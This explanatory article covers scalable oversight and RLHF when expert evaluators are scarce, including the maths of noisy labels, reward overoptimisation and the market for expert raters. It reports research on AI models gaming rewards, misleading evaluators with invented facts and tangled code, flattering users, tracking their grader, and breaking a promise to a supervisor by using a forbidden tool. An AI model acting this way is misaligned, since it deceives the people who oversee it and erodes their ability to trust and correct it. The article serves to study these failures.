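# Scalable oversight when human evaluators become scarce: training AI on expert tasks with too few qualified judges

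## What human evaluators do in AI training, and what it means to run short of them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behaviour from people who judge their work. A developer shows a person several of a model's answers, the person picks the best one, and further training makes similar answers more likely. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Almost any careful reader can judge a dinner recipe, but judging a diagnosis, a legal memo or a piece of research takes specialist training, and the people who have it are scarce and busy. Scalable oversight is research on how to give AI systems accurate feedback despite this shortage.

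Evaluators may also be called raters, labellers or annotators. "Evaluator" covers anyone whose judgment of an AI output helps to train or test the AI. An evaluator bottleneck exists when the supply of competent human judgment limits training more than computing power or the model's ability does.

### One clinical answer, from prompt to reward

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a large body of text. A pretrained model can write fluent medical prose, but it has been trained to continue text plausibly, not to help the person asking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to close part of that gap. The best-known early account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes using RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

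Suppose a developer wants the model to answer whether a doctor can prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has a urinary infection. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding. A good answer warns of this and proposes a different antibiotic or a lower warfarin dose with an early clotting test.

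A physician's work starts before the model has written anything. Someone has to choose questions worth asking and write instructions that define a good answer, for instance by saying whether a missing warning is worse than a needless one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The physician then writes a demonstration, which is an example of the answer the model should give, and the developer trains the model to imitate it, including any mistakes such as a wrong dose. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

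Next, evaluators compare answers. The model writes several answers to the warfarin question, and the physician ranks them. One answer approves the antibiotic and suggests a routine blood test next month, while another warns of the interaction. Both read well, and a rater without medical training might prefer the approving one because it is shorter and more reassuring. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is less work than writing because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. But a ranking also carries less information than a written answer. If every answer misses the interaction, the physician still ranks one first, and the data record only that it was better than the others.

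The developer then fits a reward model to the rankings. This second model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers the evaluators would probably prefer. The physician takes no part in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. They added a penalty that keeps the language model close to the version trained on demonstrations, because a language model optimised too strongly against a reward model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

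The physician returns at the end to judge the model's answers to questions that the developer kept out of training. There is usually more ranking to do after that, because comparisons are most useful for training when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. Each new model therefore needs new rankings, and old expert judgments become less useful.

A small group of evaluators can have a large effect on a model. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, and raters preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The contractors' errors can also have a large effect, because the reward model repeats them across every answer it scores.

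Those errors make reward hacking possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that maximises the formal objective while defeating its purpose. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. In RLHF, a model hacks its reward by exploiting errors in the evaluator or the reward model without doing the task better. If the physicians favoured answers with long lists of side effects, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the language model could gain reward by listing side effects irrelevant to the patient. Real cases can be harder to foresee. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to improve a method for training a model to recognise correct solutions to maths problems. The agents noticed that the most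 frequent answer to each problem was often right, which gave them a shortcut unrelated to the method under study.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. In mathematics and programming, developers can use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that no such exact check exists for much of what people want from a model, including answers to open-ended questions and long chains of actions in which several outcomes may be acceptable. For the warfarin question, a program could check whether the answer mentions bleeding, but a clinician has to judge whether the advice as a whole suits the patient.

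### What makes a task an expert task

An expert task is one whose output only people with specialist training can reliably judge, regardless of how hard the task is to do. An equation that takes a specialist to solve may be easy for a schoolchild to check by substituting the answer. Writing a legal memo is an expert task because judging the memo requires knowing which precedents the writer left out.

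*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, summer 2026) illustrates what expert judging involves. The researchers gave AI agents, which are models that work on their own with software tools, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model have shifted. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing power for experiments and access to the web. The people who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

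The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers patched. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers with high confidence, giving them scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. In the data-shift study, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". Running the code and reproducing the numbers may not reveal this kind of error. To see it, a reader needs to know what a fair test of the idea would have looked like.

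The agents could send drafts to a reviewing model, which never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision and named many of the same faults as the human experts. But its usual verdict was "Weak Reject", milder than the experts', and it listed the fatal faults among numerous small ones, so the agents treated them as about equally important. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning, but their data cannot show whether they had one, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

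The study's sample of two papers is tiny. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but laboratories have since built stronger models, so the study's evidence about what AI can do will soon be out of date. Its evidence about how much expert time judging takes should stay relevant for longer. The sample was small because each review took days and needed an expert on that exact question. At one working day per judgment, ranking answers to as many prompts as InstructGPT's raters covered would take one expert about 130 years.

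A developer also can't simply substitute experts from the same general field. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The reviewers were machine-learning researchers, but they often didn't specialize in the topic of the paper they were reviewing.

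### Three different shortages

"Not enough evaluators" can describe three situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One kind of shortage occurs when competent evaluators exist but the developer cannot find or afford enough of them. Any hospital pharmacist could grade the warfarin answer in minutes, but the developer needs thousands of such grades. Lambert reports that the companies that organise raters are themselves short of them, and that buyers must book work in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A small contract for comparisons costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. More money eases this kind of shortage, as does any method that gets more out of each judgment.

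Evaluators can run short even when experts could judge any single item, because the items arrive faster than the experts can read them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They are concerned with staff who review code rather than people who rate answers for training, but Yang and colleagues see the same pressure in training, where longer reasoning and longer interactions make each human evaluation more costly. Hiring more experts helps only temporarily, because a developer can multiply a model's output by adding computers.

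**No one can judge unaided.** In this case, adding evaluators or giving them more time does not help. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. RLHF would have no reliable signal to train on, because people's rankings would reflect how the code looks rather than what it does.

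The kind of shortage depends on circumstances. The two NeurIPS questions had too few evaluators, since each had only one or two qualified judges, who needed days to do the work. If the agents had produced a hundred papers a week, the same judges would have had too much output to evaluate.

Most proposed remedies aim mainly at one of the three:

| Shortage | Methods aimed mainly at it |
|---|---|
| Too few people | Choosing which outputs experts should label; rubrics, in which experts write scoring criteria once for repeated use; training and practice that keep people competent |
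| Too much output | Model judges, which score outputs in a person's place; verifiable rewards |
| No one can judge unaided | AI critiques and evidence for the evaluator; debate between AI systems; recursive oversight, in which AI that people can already supervise helps them to supervise stronger AI; learning from weaker supervisors |

Some of these methods help with both the volume of work and the limits of unaided judgment. An AI critique that points to the faulty line also saves an expert time, and a rubric lets a model judge work through a large volume. It matters more that other methods help with only one of the two problems. A model judge that has learned to copy pharmacists can grade a million answers overnight, which relieves the volume problem, but copying alone gives it no knowledge that the pharmacists lacked, so it doesn't help with answers they can't judge unaided.

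### Scalable oversight and how researchers measure it

The term "scalable oversight" comes from Amodei and colleagues, who applied it to objectives that a designer knows how to evaluate but lacks the resources to evaluate often. In their example, a cleaning robot should please a user who inspects the office for hours, but its day-to-day training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt.

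That is a shortage of time and money. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to ability. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Broadly defined, scalable oversight covers both problems and refers to methods meant to let limited or less capable supervisors give accurate feedback to more capable AI systems. These methods are still mostly at the research stage. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

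Research on the ability problem needs a way to keep score, and a common one is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. They let a small, weak model stand in for the human supervisor and a large, strong model for the AI under supervision. The measure compares three results on the same test. "Weak" is the score of the supervisor. "Weak-to-strong" is the score of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. "Strong ceiling" is the score of the strong model after training on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula as:

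$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, and the strong model gets 72% after learning from the supervisor but would have got 80% with correct labels. The method has recovered 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

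PGR varies widely with the method. On a set of chat preferences, Wen and colleagues reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods by hand, while their AI agents found a method that reached 0.97. When they tried another of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

PGR is a share of a gap, so a PGR of 0.6 can mean a gain of twelve points or of half a point. Computing the ceiling also requires correct labels, which do not exist for the million lines of code. Every PGR figure therefore comes from a task for which someone already had the answers, and applying it to tasks that no one can judge is an extrapolation.

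## What the reward signal loses when evaluators are few, wrong or inattentive

Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, to turn evaluators' choices between answers into a reward model's scores. The formula is simple enough to show fairly precisely what training loses when those choices are few, wrong or careless.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

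$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that evaluators pick the better answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

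In the earlier warfarin question, one answer warns of the drug interaction and the other approves the antibiotic. If a half-trained reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.2, it predicts that a physician will choose the warning with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. If the physician does, the loss is 0.37 and the training step widens the gap between the scores slightly. If a hurried rater chooses the approving answer instead, the loss is 1.17 and the step narrows the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the wrong one. Because the model already scores the correct answer higher, one wrong label in this example cancels the effect of about two correct ones.

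### How often evaluators agree

A small team can produce many comparisons, as InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors did. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so rankings for 33,000 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

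The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group whose judgments were not used in training agreed on 77.3%. Raters choosing at random would agree on 50%. If every comparison had a right answer and each rater erred independently at rate e, two raters would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 72.6% agreement would imply an error rate of about 16%. This estimate is rough because raters also differ in taste.

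More recent figures are no higher. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites 73% agreement among people judging whether an article supports a summary of it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowd workers compare answers from a widely used public dataset, and their choices matched its existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Neither group consisted of specialists judging work in their own field. The NeurIPS committees, in older experiments, came closer to that. They agreed on about three quarters of the papers, which is similar to the InstructGPT contractors' rate but worse after allowing for chance. If each committee accepts about a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would already agree on 62.5%. The reviewers' agreement was a third of the way from chance to full agreement, and the contractors' was 45% of the way.

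### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose each comparison counts as +1 if the rater prefers A and −1 if the rater prefers B, and careful raters would produce an average of m. If a rater flips a random fraction e of the labels, the average becomes (1 − e)m − em = (1 − 2e)m. The labels vary about as much as before, but their average is closer to zero. The number of labels needed to distinguish that average from zero grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one.

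| Error rate | Worth of one label | Labels needed to match 1,000 error-free ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | about 1,560 |
| 27% | 0.21 | about 4,730 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A rater who is wrong 27% of the time thus has to supply about three times as many labels as one who is wrong 10% of the time. A developer choosing between them should pay the better rater up to about three times as much per label. The rule applies to close comparisons, where even careful raters would disagree. Where careful raters would all agree, the worse rater has to supply between six and seven times as many labels.

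All this arithmetic relies on mistakes that cancel out. If five raters each err independently 27% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 13% of the time, and with 25 raters the figure falls below 1%. Now suppose instead that on 27% of the questions every rater makes the same mistake, perhaps because none of them has heard of the drug interaction. Then 25 raters are still wrong on 27% of the questions, and so are 25,000. If b is the error that all raters share and s² is the variance of their individual errors, the expected squared error of an average over n raters is

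$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More labels reduce only the part of the error that depends on n. If 80% of all possible raters would prefer the approving answer, which is the dangerous one, its fitted Bradley-Terry score settles log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, above the other answer's. More labels make the estimate of that lead more precise but don't remove it.

High agreement can even result from shared errors. Gehrmann asked several language models whether articles supported their summaries, and the models matched the human labels between 70% and 74% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 60% of items, but two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 89%. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but Gehrmann thinks the two models rely on similar features of the text. Adding a second such model as a judge therefore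 provides much less information than adding an independent judge.

Developers may not notice bad labels, whether the errors are random or shared. Wu recounts that the public dataset UltraFeedback contained a scoring bug, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. A manual inspection found the bug months after release. Wu also deliberately flipped labels and trained reward models on them. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by less than one percentage point, a drop that few quality checks would catch. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive to wrong labels. It halved at 16% wrong labels for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one.

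Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Laypeople are most likely to need a specialist on close pairs, which is one reason to choose carefully which items experts label.

### Differences that evaluators overlook

In another of Wu's experiments, crowd workers chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Workers failed to object in 91% of these trials. One participant had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed a muddled answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A fluent written justification is therefore poor evidence that a rater compared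 the answers with care, although the 91% figure is not an error rate for the original choices.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds inattention into the mathematics. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their scores. Xing replaces this with

$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would find after full deliberation. The multiplier β is how much attention the evaluator gives that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as preferring the answer on the left or the shorter one. All three can vary from pair to pair.

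A near-even vote can mean that the answers are close in value, or that they differ greatly in a way that is hard to spot. Suppose one answer leaves out a lethal interaction, so that Δ is 4, but raters are skimming and β is 0.1. About 60% of them will choose the safe answer. They would split the same way over a trivial difference of 0.4 if they paid full attention. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives both pairs the same small reward gap.

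More data of the same kind cannot separate the two cases, because the votes depend only on the sum η + βΔ. For any set of true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. A larger reward model doesn't help either, because the labels don't contain the missing information. A developer needs some other measurement, such as how the votes change when evaluators have more time.

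Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because the flaw that separates B from C is easy to see. The Bradley-Terry model must give each answer a single score, and B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's, even though most raters prefer A to both B and C.

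The model also implies that a developer should consider how much attention raters give, not only how many labels they produce. When attention is low, the information in a label grows with the square of β. This is the (1 − 2e)² rule in another form, because inattention causes the rater's errors. Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of labels a developer needs, and ten labels given with full attention carry roughly as much information as a thousand given with a tenth of it. Xing proves that the sum of this attended information across all labels limits what any method can learn, even one that chooses its questions adaptively. Under this model, a few hours of a specialist's careful work can provide more information than a large contract for quick ratings.

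Some evidence suggests that real votes behave this way. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and looked for patterns that no single set of scores can represent, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected by chance, and the excess was largest for coding questions. Xing acknowledges that pooling voters with different tastes could have the same effect. The 4.2% is also small enough that a single score per model works well for ranking whole chatbots.

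### Optimising against an imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning makes label errors worse because the language model learns to exploit them. Researchers call the resulting decline in real quality overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

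They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

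In these formulas, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to attention). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so it doesn't reveal the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

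With fewer labels, the gold score peaks lower. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more labels helped. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gold score rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This closely fitted their results for 600 to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under their law, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable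 score slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. The distance a language model can safely move from its starting point also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with few expert labels should stop optimising sooner.

This is fairly good news for a developer short of experts, because having a tenth of the labels means moving only one step down a slowly rising curve. The curve kept its shape even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But both experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that this setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If all human evaluators shared an error, the gold score would include it and neither curve would show it.

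### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators in place of the gold model. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to read it, test it and say whether it was correct. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers already had the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

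RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the model was right. The evaluators got worse at their job:

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
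| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so a reward model trained on those judgments would learn to prefer wrong answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not reduced their effort. The trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and it wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write.

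Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. Neither could favour the truth, so training could only improve persuasion. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chat preferences, using a newer model and supplying the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper does not mention it.

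The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the measurements of people remain valid. They support the narrower claim that when the source of reward cannot check the facts, training can produce answers that careful people find harder to judge. This applies to a developer whose evaluators lack the expertise for the task.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on that code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found a large increase in responses that earned the top rating, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading after RLHF. Lambert cites a released product, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users so heavily after an April 2025 update that it endorsed one person's claim to be God. Chandna and colleagues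 accept that such behavior occurs in production, but attribute it to training on feedback from users, who may reward flattery more readily than paid raters do.

### Models that track their grader

A model can exploit an evaluator's errors without representing the evaluator at all, since training reinforces whatever scored well. More worryingly, it may learn to work out what the evaluator wants and deliver it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the evaluator rewards the right thing.

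To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the automatic grader favours single quotation marks in code while the leadership favours double ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. The prompt mentions neither preference, because the model might then recognise a test. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader favours, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right one.

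They applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capability that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more, though the trend was weak or mixed on some evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the preference changed little.

The same shift appeared in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. An early snapshot of the model broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the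 grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The graders in these experiments were automatic, and the o3 results come from unreleased snapshots of a single training run, so they do not show how a finished model treats human evaluators. But they are a reason to reassess the harm a shortage of evaluators could do. The late snapshot's 9% depended on a belief about what the grader would reward, even though it looks like honesty. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to behave worst where oversight is absent or flawed, as it is on an expert task without a competent evaluator.

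## How many expert evaluators there are and whether the pool is shrinking

The New York Times reported in August 2026 that Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. According to Mercor's own figures, reported in The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, in July it was billing customers at a rate of over $2 billion a year and paying 60% to 70% of that to contractors. That is between $3.3 million and $3.8 million a day, which is consistent with the Times's figure given how fast Mercor was growing.

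If the $4 million is a daily average over a seven-day week, each of the 30,000 contractors earns about $930 a week. That is roughly nine hours' work at $100 an hour or 19 hours' at $50, so together they would do the work of between 7,000 and 14,000 full-time staff.

Other suppliers' counts of their experts are hard to compare. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 workers with degrees, probably including many who rarely take on work. Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time, according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese account of the trade in training data. Developers can't tell from these totals how many people could judge a particular answer. A company with tens of thousands of professionals may have only one or two who could have reviewed the NeurIPS papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote.

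### What the experts produce and earn

Much of the work has shifted from ranking answers, as people did to train InstructGPT, to writing detailed criteria for good ones. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a job with Mercor. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other contractors then reviewed it. Developers want these lists for work that has no automatic check, such as financial analysis or advertising. Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later.

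Experts also help build practice tasks for AI agents. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them, for the research group Epoch AI. Each task consists of an instruction, such as finding the growth rates of several companies, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. One supplier estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task to train a model, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can waste more money than it saves.

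The best-paid specialists earn about what they would charge a client. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120. Ordinary rates are much lower. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles with a median rate of $50 an hour. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertise in each field:

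| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

The platforms recruit in different countries, which probably explains part of the gap. But even among roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance combined is $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. These broad categories probably mix senior specialists with people who have only basic training. The site earns referral fees from this market, and experts may not have accepted the advertised rates.

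### Whether developers can afford enough experts

Total spending on expert work is uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that laboratories were spending over $10 billion that year on training data, most of it from about five companies. This looks high compared with the known sales of data suppliers. In 2024, Surge AI made about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes figure cited by 虎嗅网, and Scale AI made about $870 million. The Information saw documents showing that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Sales at these companies may have grown quickly, and laboratories also employ experts directly, but both would have had to add a great deal to reach $10 billion.

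OpenAI's own forecast is lower still. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the company expects to spend $500 million on acquiring training data in 2026, falling to $200 million a year by the end of the decade. That category may leave out some expert labour, so the forecast is weak evidence of how much judgment OpenAI expects to buy.

Computing costs far more than expert time. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. A tenth of that would buy 19 million hours of expert time at $100 an hour, or about 9,500 people working full-time for a year. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, the blogger ddkang argues that human data probably costs more than computing in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Both claims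 can be true, because a research and development budget covers many experiments besides the final training of one model.

The largest laboratories could therefore afford many more experts than they use. Recruiting them may not be the main difficulty either. A startup founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard," and several people told them that managing contractors and checking their work was harder. But this evidence is about large occupations at current demand, so it doesn't show that a developer could find fifty people able to judge research on one narrow question, or that the same experts will be available in twenty years.

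### The pipeline argument

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, set out the case for a future shortage in a May 2026 guest article for VentureBeat. The argument runs as follows:

1. Knowledge work offers no stable and unambiguous reward, so an AI system can't master it by practising against itself.
2. Further progress therefore needs people who can catch errors and give good feedback.
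3. People develop that judgment through years of junior work.
4. AI is taking over junior work.
5. The supply of people able to judge AI will therefore shrink, even though nobody has decided that it should.

Al-Dahle compares this with the loss of Roman concrete and Gothic building techniques, and attributes those losses to plague, conquest or collapsing institutions. In this case, a series of sensible business decisions would be enough to cause the decline. A firm that replaces its junior analysts saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of senior analysts affects the whole profession years later. The decline could also go unnoticed, because models trained on the experts' past work would still score well on benchmarks.

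Al-Dahle accepts that researchers may find a way to train models on knowledge work without human judgment, but argues that they have not found one yet. According to the article, written scoring criteria can only partly replace that judgment because they contain only what their author knew to measure.

### Does knowledge work need human judges?

Al-Dahle draws a contrast with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without human examples. Go has fixed rules, and every game ends with a clear result. A court, however, may reinterpret a statute and make previously sound legal advice wrong, and it may take years to learn whether a medical diagnosis was correct.

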